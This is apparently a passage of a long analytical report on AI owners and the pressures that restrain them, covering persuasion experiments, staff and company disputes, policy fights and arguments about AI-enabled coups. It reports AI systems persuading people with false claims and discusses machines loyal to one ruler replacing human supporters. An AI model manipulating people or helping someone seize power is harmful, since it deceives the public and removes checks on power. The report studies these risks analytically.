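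The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best debaters could win £1,000, and they earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

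| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved, in points | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. No individual human was reliably better than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

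The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of similar length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups of persuaders who made more claims shifted opinion further.

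False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them inaccurate information, and their sense that the partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. If readers can't judge accuracy for themselves, the accuracy of what they read depends largely on whoever builds or runs the system.

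The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, their conversations added 6.6 pence to the average donation, and the AI's added 21.3 pence. This result could not be assumed, because Hackenburg and some of the same colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that changes in attitude and in behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action.

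### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect on opinions was temporary. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

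A shift of 1.9 points is not negligible for one short conversation, and people were probably not just being polite to the researchers when they answered ten months later. But an elite that wants a lasting change in opinion would have to keep paying for it. In Kunievsky's model of cheap persuasion, a majority the elite builds this year lasts into the next. If opinion mostly drifts back, the elite has much less reason to shift it in advance. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would produce a larger or more lasting change.

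Getting people's attention may cost more than producing the arguments. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. At that rate, a campaign could hold one such conversation with each of a million voters for £2.8 million, far less than the AI industry's networks spent on the congressional elections. However, people who join paid surveys have agreed to sit and read, while many voters would close the window. Election law in many countries also forbids paying voters.

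All this makes persuasion a better investment for a rich person than it was a few years ago, at least where people will read long messages. It also makes him less dependent on canvassers, who can refuse to argue for something they find repugnant or tell a newspaper about the script. A campaign that uses AI needs far fewer of them, but it depends on the company that supplies the system, which can decide which positions its models can be used to promote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give suppliers influence even if every campaign had equal access. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

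The experiments are weaker evidence about winning over someone close to you, because the participants and persuaders were strangers. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. A guard has years of evidence about how his employer treats him, and 37 factual claims in quick succession may not change his mind about that.

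### From volunteers to guards, generals and billionaires

Small experiments are useful for showing that a motive exists. If students pass up real money to punish a principal for distrusting them, they must care about something besides money. Such experiments are much less useful for showing how strong that motive would be against a large bribe, because a student who gives up a few francs to punish distrust might accept it for a year's salary.

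In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues gave pairs of villagers in north-east India much larger sums to divide, up to 20,000 rupees, or several months' wages. One villager proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, both got nothing. People often reject insulting offers when the sums are small. As the total rose, villagers became less likely to refuse the same proportion of it, and at the highest stakes they hardly ever did. A tycoon could take this as a sign that enough money overcomes resentment. Ginges and colleagues found the reverse among absolutists, but they used imaginary money instead of real payments. The obvious way to settle this would be to offer people a large real payment to compromise a sacred value, but that experiment would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

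These experiments also leave out the rival who makes a better offer, and loyalty as defined here can't be observed without one. A more direct test would be to hire people for several months on equal pay, treat half of them with much more respect and trust, and then have a stranger offer each of them money to break a promise to the employer. If the well-treated half turned down larger sums, the employer could compare the value of that loyalty with what it had cost him. Even so, the pressure to break the promise would be much weaker than the pressure on a guard whose family is in danger.

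Generals also have to guess what other generals will do, and they may be killed if they pick the losing side. A participant in a trust game decides alone and doesn't face that risk. The Praetorian guards who abandoned Julianus were responding to Severus's approaching army, and soldiers who genuinely liked Julianus might have done the same. A laboratory game with one principal and one agent can show that distrust causes resentment, but not whether that resentment would be enough to start a coup.

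The main difficulty in testing how billionaires respond to offers is making the stakes large enough. No researcher could offer a man with $10 billion the $6.5 billion that the earlier formula gives as his price, and a £1 bonus and a year's salary would be equally trivial to him. Researchers could still ask him hypothetical questions, as Ginges and colleagues asked the settlers, and vary at random whether a proposed limit on his company came with money, public honour or the same limit on his rivals. He would have nothing at stake, so his answers would be poor evidence of the sum he would accept, but they might still show whether offering him money made him angrier.

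## How the owners and staff of AI companies have responded to money and pressure

Rival companies, governments and campaigners can offer or threaten far more than any experimenter can, and since 2023 they have made real offers and threats to the owners and staff of the leading AI companies. How these people respond depends partly on what they want, and a large survey of technology founders gives some idea of that.

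### What technology founders want

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a survey from February 2017. The researchers approached 4,245 founders and chief executives picked at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 (16%) replied. The analysis covers the 603 who were US citizens or residents. Most were millionaires, and they typically ran a company with about 100 employees.

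The survey asked which of four statements came closest to their views. The table compares their answers with those of party donors and of millionaires in the general public.

| What the government should do | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
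| Tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly but not tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Among founders, 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, but 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the founders' dislike of regulation. Broockman and colleagues asked some founders whether Uber, the taxi app, could fairly raise fares when demand was high, and 93% said yes. They asked others whether florists could fairly raise prices on a holiday, and 96% said yes, though presumably few had a financial interest in florists. Most of the public thought it unfair for florists to do this. Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the founders' views,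 while biology students there were closer to ordinary Democrats on regulation.

If AI owners think like these founders, a government would find it easier to get money from them than get an inspector into their buildings, as the earlier formula for the price of control also suggests. But a founder gives up nothing by supporting a tax in a survey, and a founder with 100 employees may have little in common with the head of a leading AI company.

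The survey is also old. Neil Malhotra, one of its authors, told The Hill in 2024 that some prominent founders and investors had turned right since about 2020. According to a *Washington Post* analysis of donations by the 100 richest Americans, relayed by FlowingData (2025), many of the richest people in technology moved to the Republicans in 2024. The party, led by Donald Trump, had promised them limits on AI regulation.

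The shift to the right seems to have been strongest at the very top. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Trump. A study of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies of all kinds, described in ProMarket, found a moderate shift to the left, mostly because new people had replaced their predecessors. Some of the richest founders may have cared enough about regulation to change parties over it, which would make the survey's main result more relevant to AI owners.

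Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that by May 2026, American billionaires were proposing their own remedies for the inequality AI might cause, to try to head off a popular revolt. The elite makes the same kind of offer in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of extending the vote when it shares some of its money but keeps its power.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

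By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had full legal control, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. The threat to resign therefore gave the staff market leverage, which automation would weaken. The threat also restored a chief executive's power after a board had tried to limit it, so workers' leverage does not necessarily restrain the people at the top.

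The staff had a strong financial reason to sign. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But an employee would also have signed the letter if they admired Altman, believed that OpenAI's mission needed the company to survive, or had no strong opinion and didn't want to be one of the last few who hadn't signed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that some staff had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, though she was a party to the dispute.

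Comparing signing rates among employees with large and small shareholdings would help to separate these motives. If new employees with few shares signed as readily as those about to become rich, equity can't have been the main reason. For at least two signatories, the letter was not a sign of lasting attachment to Altman or OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman before signing, left in May 2024. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September. Each founded a new AI company.

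A better test is whether someone will give up money. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Under the earlier formula, accepting that loss means he valued his freedom to speak at 1.9 or more, almost four times the value the main example assumed for control of a company.

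That figure is too high if he expected to earn well afterwards. He kept the shares in the end, because OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. His refusal shows that some people in the industry can't easily be bought, though not how many.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tried to build a new AI laboratory by hiring researchers from his competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks several well-known OpenAI researchers had gone to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new laboratory's chief scientist. Another denied receiving $100 million. Altman had good reason to exaggerate the offers, because larger offers made the people who stayed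 look more devoted.

Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years. Zuckerberg then met him in person and raised the offer to about $250 million, which he accepted. He received the extra money and the personal attention at the same time, so either may have persuaded him.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, reportedly refused a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, after people had taken his refusal as evidence that money couldn't buy everyone. Someone who refuses an offer may only be waiting for a better one, or for his circumstances to change.

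Dario Amodei said that many of his employees at Anthropic had turned down offers from Meta because they believed in Anthropic's mission. SignalFire, an investment firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 64% of Meta's. This fits Heath's finding that people care more about worthwhile work than others expect.

Staff may also have stayed at Anthropic for the simpler reason that their shares were rising in value. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. An employee with shares worth $20 million in March would have had almost $60 million six months later, before allowing for dilution from new shares. A person with no interest in the mission might have stayed for that gain alone. Loyalty would be much easier to test at a company whose shares were falling, because staff would have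 to give up money to stay.

Some researchers left Meta's new laboratory within weeks, and at least two of them returned to OpenAI. Zuckerberg could hire able people with very large sums, but he had more trouble keeping all of them. The offers also helped people who never moved, because OpenAI raised pay to keep its staff.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

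This appeal was larger than the OpenAI letter but had little in common with it. The employees in 2023 threatened to leave, whereas those in 2026 made no threat and directed their request to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, which gave each owner a reason to carry on in the meantime.

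The owners partly supported the statement. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Zhao of Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within a day. Neither company gave anything up by endorsing it.

The endorsements could still be sincere. An owner who would accept a limit that also binds his rivals, as in the earlier model of rank, would ask for exactly this. But an owner who expected the government to do nothing could endorse the letter just as easily. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatures were anonymous, which suggests that some employees still did not feel entirely safe.

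### Anthropic and its pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training more powerful systems if its safety measures were inadequate, even if its competitors continued. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral pledge. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

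The pressure here came from market competition. Anthropic gained freedom by dropping a limit on itself, and it lost only reputation. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the old pledge, because no law or contract required the company to keep it. Anthropic therefore had the same commitment problem as a ruler whose promises nobody else can enforce.

Its argument may still be right. One company's pause would do little good if four others carried on, and a pledge that everyone expects the company to break is worth little. But almost any company with a serious competitor could use the same argument to reject almost any voluntary limit.

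### The dispute with the defence department

In the same weeks, Anthropic kept two other limits, at some risk. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, which wanted to be free to use Anthropic's AI system, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred the company's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). (The administration calls the department the Department of War.) He used two laws meant to protect the government from risky suppliers.

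The department used two kinds of pressure. Ending the contract was ordinary market leverage, since any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Hegseth's order also barred the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it, which was non-market pressure because no private customer could do that.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the use of one law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the order under the other law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), that court attributed the order to the company's refusal to accept a contract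 term and found no connection with its public statements about AI safety.

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws define risk differently. The appeals court read the law before it as covering any supplier that could deny the government something it needed, whatever the supplier's motive. The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from some researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

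Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in mid-November, notes that Anthropic had challenged the September ruling. Until Anthropic wins, contractors who use Claude in defence work face legal risks. The California ruling doesn't remove these risks, because the government needs only one of the two laws.

Anthropic had kept its limits and lost defence business as a result. The contract was a small loss. Even if the department had paid all $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised sales, which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026. The ban was a bigger danger. In court papers the company warned that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue, though it had reason to give a high figure because it was suing over the loss.

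Refusing also brought some benefits. Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's US download chart during the dispute, and employees who had chosen the company for its principles had a new reason to stay. These benefits make it hard to say how much of the refusal came from conviction. But they came after the decision, and no one at Anthropic could have counted on them when the government was threatening to shut it out.

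One company's refusal could not stop the department from getting a capable AI system, because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline the government had set for Anthropic, and said the agreement contained similar protections. The department still had fewer sellers to choose from than Montesinos had in Peru's Congress.

### Audits by law and by promise

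State legislators have tried to limit AI companies without asking for their agreement. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois requires audits, so a company can't choose whether anyone checks its work. The direct cost to the owners is mostly the auditors' fees, though an audit might also uncover something that delays a product.

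The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The federal government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) quotes Trump calling this approach "self-policing".

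SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by a board committee. Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They set deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date too.

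By early December, the owners had given up very little, and none of these deadlines had passed. They can choose their own auditors, and no court can fine them for leaving the accord. The White House had not backed its request with a strong threat. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

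The accord may have benefited the owners if it makes a binding federal law less likely. This is closer to co-optation than to coercion, because the companies gained a say in how the government would supervise them. An auditor could still make a difference by publishing embarrassing findings that customers, courts and state legislators could use.

Anthropic signed the accord four days after the appeals court ruled against the company. The administration was punishing Anthropic for some limits on its technology while asking it to promise others. This was consistent from the government's point of view, because the limits it asked for restricted only the company, unlike the earlier ones, which restricted the government.

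### California's tax on billionaires

A tax doesn't depend on promises from the people who pay it. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. A health workers' union proposed it to replace federal healthcare money that Congress had cut. According to Dolan and Iyer in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, about 250 people would have had to pay, many of them owners of technology companies.

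California voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that billionaires spent $378 million against it, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the opposition. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote.

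The owners spent little compared with what they stood to lose: less than 0.4% of the $100 billion the union expected the tax to raise. A Stanford study cited in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* estimated that it might raise only $30 billion, in which case they spent about 1.3%. Brin alone paid more than a quarter of the campaign's cost, although Winters's account of rich people and the courts might suggest that each billionaire would leave the campaign to the others.

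Money explains his spending less well than it seems to. The Stanford study counts him among the billionaires who had already left California, taking about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of reach of the tax. If his departure protected him, he spent $102 million fighting a tax he would not have owed. He may have doubted that the courts would accept his move, or feared that other states would copy the tax. He may also have believed what he said in public when he compared the proposal with the socialism of the Soviet Union, where he was born.

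The threat to leave gives the owners market leverage, because California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure partly for this reason. In June the union offered to lower the rate to 2%, but his office still called the tax fundamentally flawed. Leaving caused the owners some trouble, but they did not lose control of their companies, since a founder can keep his voting shares when he moves.

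Spending on advertising probably helped to defeat the tax. Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that earlier polls showed modest support, which fell as opponents filled television, phones and mailboxes with advertisements. But as with the election spending by AI companies, nobody can separate the effect of the money from other influences. Newsom, his elected successor and the largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, while two Nobel prizewinning economists, one of them Acemoglu, supported it.

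Voters were willing to tax the rich in other ways. On the same day, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, Washington State's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for high earners. The founders in the 2017 survey also supported taxes on high incomes. A wealth tax affects them differently because most of a founder's fortune is in shares, and selling shares to pay the tax could also reduce their voting power in the company. Some owners may therefore have seen Proposition 40 as a threat to their control as well as their money.

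### Which pressure moved the owners

The table sets out who pressed the owners, by what means, and with what result.

| Case | Who applied the pressure | Lever | What the owners gave up | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Staff, with jobs waiting at Microsoft | Market | Their decision to dismiss Altman | Three directors lost their seats |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Competitors | Market | A limit on the company itself | Some reputation |
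| Defence dispute, from early 2026 | The US defence department | Both | Nothing on the disputed uses | Defence business, and some of its contractors' |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Staff, joined by executives | Non-market | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Illinois's audit law | State legislators | Non-market | The choice of whether to have audits | Auditors' fees |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The president | Non-market, but voluntary | A promise of audits and reviews | Little so far |
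| California's Proposition 40, November 2026 | A health workers' union | Non-market | Nothing | $378 million in campaign spending |

Market pressure had the fastest effects, but it did not restrain a company in either of the first two cases. It brought back a chief executive whom a board had removed and led Anthropic to drop a safety pledge. Employees and competitors use their leverage for their own purposes, which may have nothing to do with protecting the public.

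The weakness of the non-market pressure explains its poor results better than the owners' strength does. The letter contained no threat, the accord has no penalty, and the tax never became law. None of them shows how an owner would respond to a limit that a government was determined to enforce. The defence dispute comes closest. In that case the owner refused and went to court, as the earlier models predict for someone rich enough to fight back.

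Anthropic's two decisions of early 2026 also suggest that whether a company keeps a principle depends on what it could lose by keeping it. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which could have lost it its place among the leading companies if its competitors had carried on. It kept its limits on weapons and surveillance, which put a smaller part of its business at risk, at least at first. Its leaders may also have thought one commitment would do more good than the other, so the comparison doesn't show how much Anthropic would risk to keep either.

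## Arguments about AI owners who no longer need other people

If AI systems could have done the work of OpenAI's staff in 2023, the directors could have accepted the resignations. Several writers have asked what would restrain AI owners who needed no workers, customers or soldiers. Nobody can test their answers yet, because every rich elite so far has depended on other people.

### The argument from mutual need

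*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 forum essay, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness.

1. Owners have shared their wealth mainly because they needed other people. Machines multiplied what a worker could produce, but a thousand times zero is still zero, so a factory without workers made nothing. Owners also needed educated staff, and customers who could afford their goods.
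2. AI and robots that can do anything a person can do would replace workers instead of multiplying their output.
3. Owners would then lose nothing by leaving everyone else out. The essay imagines 10,000 people who control all the automated industry and trade its products among themselves. Strikers would be withholding work that nobody wanted, and robot soldiers would never side with a crowd out of sympathy.
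4. Anything the owners still shared would therefore depend on their goodwill.

The essay applies this to a proposal by Sam Altman. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that governments should tax capital instead of labour and use the money to give citizens wealth and ownership. According to the essay, this probably would not last, because shares are only pieces of paper if a few people control the machines.

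The claim about customers can be true even though companies need someone to buy their goods, because a customer is useful to an owner only if he brings something the owner wants. Suppose an owner's robots make goods worth 100. The state taxes him 40 and gives the money to citizens, who spend it on his goods. He gets his money back, but he has given away goods worth 40, which he could have traded with another owner for a yacht. Under full automation, customers who live on his taxes only make him poorer.

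The claim that owners share mainly out of need is easier to dispute, because states also make them share by force.

### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the comments on the essay. He agreed that human labour will probably have no real economic value in the long run, but argued that states collect taxes by threatening force, so people who live on tax revenue don't depend on the kindness of companies. A state could also own the machines. And in a democracy, citizens have formal power over the state through the vote, so they don't depend only on its goodwill.

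Christiano also argued that the owners are in the same position as everyone else, because almost everything a rich person has today is a legal title and an expectation that the police and courts will enforce it. If titles can keep their force without physical power behind them, perhaps votes can too. He added that if power had to follow physical importance, we would expect workers to have taken the factories from the shareholders long ago.

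Christiano thinks AI could even strengthen formal law. A government now relies on officials and soldiers to do what they have promised, but engineers may be able to build machines that reliably do what their designers intended. Such machines would help whoever has formal authority, and he sees no reason why they should help owners more than a government, which commands the army and sets the taxes.

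Present taxes on capital gains are inefficient and would probably raise little money. He conceded that AI would weaken an important check on governments, the possibility of a revolution or a coup. Armies would also find an AI system harder to inspect than a tank. He concluded that countries would need stronger formal checks, such as ones to ensure that an automated army answers to the voters.

The essay's author replied that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia. At present, companies accept limits because of competitors, boycotts and laws, and politicians pass those laws because they need votes. Once people in power no longer needed the public, they would gradually find out what they could get away with. Christiano had pointed to kings, who ruled without much physical power of their own. The author answered that kings kept their thrones as long as their lords trusted them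 to settle disputes, and that most kings lost power after firearms and industry made feudalism obsolete.

The author also argued that a revolution would put today's workers' lives and fairly comfortable standard of living at risk for an uncertain gain, whereas owners with robots would risk almost nothing and could get most of what they wanted by lobbying. State ownership of the machines would not help most people, the author argued, because they would have no leverage over the state either.

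Christiano seems right that owners can share without needing anyone, as taxpayers do every year. The disagreement is over how long a government will keep enforcing the public's claims once it no longer needs the public. Countries that live on minerals offer some evidence, because a small part of the population can produce much of their wealth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that a few people often control such economies, which typically have poor records of democratic freedom. Norway is an exception, and it invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that an established democracy can keep control of wealth that few of its people produce. But Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except oil, so it is a weak test of what happens when a government no longer needs the public.

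### Buying talent

The blogger L Rudolf L argues that AI would make money more powerful, because talent is currently hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but it still fell far behind. One reason for such failures is that employers without talent can't easily recognise it in others. Talented people are also rare, and the best of them often care more about their work than about pay. In 2025, for example, some researchers turned down enormous sums from Meta.

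If AI could replace able people, anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies of an excellent researcher as he wanted. The copies would have no cause they preferred to his. A rich person would get better results for his money, and an able person without money would lose the main way of rising in the world.

One pair of rocket companies is weak evidence, especially since Musk was rich too. Being able to copy an AI researcher also gives rich people limited power, because if they can all hire the same one, none of them gains an advantage over the others. The supplier can also refuse some customers or uses, as the US defence department found when it wanted to use Claude without restrictions. Rudolf's argument therefore applies more strongly to the owners of AI systems than to the rich in general.

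*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economist's account of a worst case, considers what would happen if AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run the best systems themselves. The leading companies could no longer coerce a country by cutting off its access to AI. But the rich would still not need workers, so breaking up the AI companies would solve only part of the problem.

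### Machines in place of supporters

Anyone who wants to rule also needs people who will support him against opponents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems loyal to one person could remove this need. At present even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Leaders would have reason to want obedient systems even if they did not intend to seize power, and a government might adopt such systems quickly in a war or other crisis.

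In selectorate theory, the fewer supporters a leader needs, the less he has to spend on them. A leader who needs none pays only for his machines, and he loses his reason to provide roads and courts. Machines might also solve the problem of the able vizier, since an AI system could judge plots well without joining one.

But reaching that position might be harder than keeping it. Forethought points out that a ruler could later replace even his closest allies with AI. A general who sees this coming has reason not to help, because nothing would make the ruler keep his promise of a reward once AI could do the general's job. This is the same commitment problem that kept the landowners from disbanding their army.

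*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, which is nearly the opposite of Forethought's view. It argues that these states depend on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, and punishment would not deter them.

Whether the loyalty is sincere matters less than this objection suggests, because a ruler needs his guards to obey even when a rival offers them more. A machine that nobody can bribe would do that better than most generals. Unpredictability is a stronger objection, because a ruler whose machines do not reliably do what he expects has replaced people he understood with something he doesn't. How well machines could serve as supporters therefore depends on how well he can control them.

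### Owners who have no force of their own

Christiano points out that owners hold only titles, and some writers conclude from this that the owners would lose everything too. In 2026 many people in technology worried about a "permanent underclass", the idea that once AI does all the work, nobody who is poor can ever become rich. Some concluded that they should make as much money as possible while they could, perhaps by joining an AI company.

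Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) that neither money nor shares would save the owners of AI. He pictures a pyramid with automated industry at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of owners in between. The machines can run without the owners, who contribute no work, and the state does not need them because it can give the machines orders directly. In a war, the state might demand the owners' factories and planes. If they objected, it could arrest them and transfer their shares, and the machines would keep doing the same jobs.

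The usual reply is that countries that respect property do better than countries that seize it. Borretti answers that this is true only because wealth now depends on people, who work less hard if they expect the state to take what they produce, whereas an AI system would keep working. He applies the same reasoning to the state. Human officials sleep, know less than the machines and decide slowly, so states that leave more decisions to AI would win wars, and the people in charge would eventually have only a ceremonial role.

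Another 2026 essay on the permanent underclass reaches a similar conclusion, partly by drawing on Roman history, in which soldiers eventually displaced the senators who had relied on them. It predicts that any small group that gets control of the strongest AI will shut down its competitors, and that visible wealth would mark people as threats. It also expresses doubt that any leading AI company is ready to face even a few dozen armed men.

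These arguments expose a weakness in the owners' position, but they assume that the machines would obey the state. If the systems in the factories and the army took their instructions from an owner, the state could change who legally owned the company without gaining control of those systems. Borretti replies that a state which forbids companies to own nuclear weapons or fighter jets would not let them own autonomous weapons either. Christiano expects that the US government would step in if Musk began building thousands of automated tanks. That seems right if the preparations were made openly in a well-run country, but less certain if the government already depended on one company for its own systems.

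Dispossessing the owners would not by itself help anyone else, because a government that needed no one could ignore the public as easily as an owner could. But the danger of being dispossessed gives owners a reason to accept limits. Suppose five equally rich owners expect that, without legal checks, one of them will end up with five times his present wealth and each of the others will lose 99%. With the logarithmic welfare used earlier, an owner who thinks his chance of winning is one in five would give up as much as 96% of his wealth for rules that protected what he had left. He would refuse to give up half only if he put his chance of winning above 63%. Forethought also argues, without numbers, that powerful people who don't know who will come out on top have good reason to want strong protections.

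The example leaves out the value an owner places on control, and founders of successful companies tend to be confident of their chances. But it suggests that the best time to offer such rules is while several companies are still closely matched.

### What each pressure depends on

The table compares six pressures that now restrain rich people. The last column lists possible safeguards, none of which anyone has tested against very capable AI.

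| Pressure | What it depends on | What AI could weaken | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | A state that can find wealth and seize it | Revenue from wages and sales; the state's independence from a few large taxpayers | Taxes on land, shares and computing facilities; public ownership of some AI |
| Votes | A government that obeys election results | Its economic need for voters; voters' ability to keep up with events | Courts and armed forces that answer to the law; several AI suppliers for the state |
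| Strikes | Work that owners need and cannot get elsewhere | The need for workers | Jobs that the law reserves for people; a share for citizens in the control of AI |
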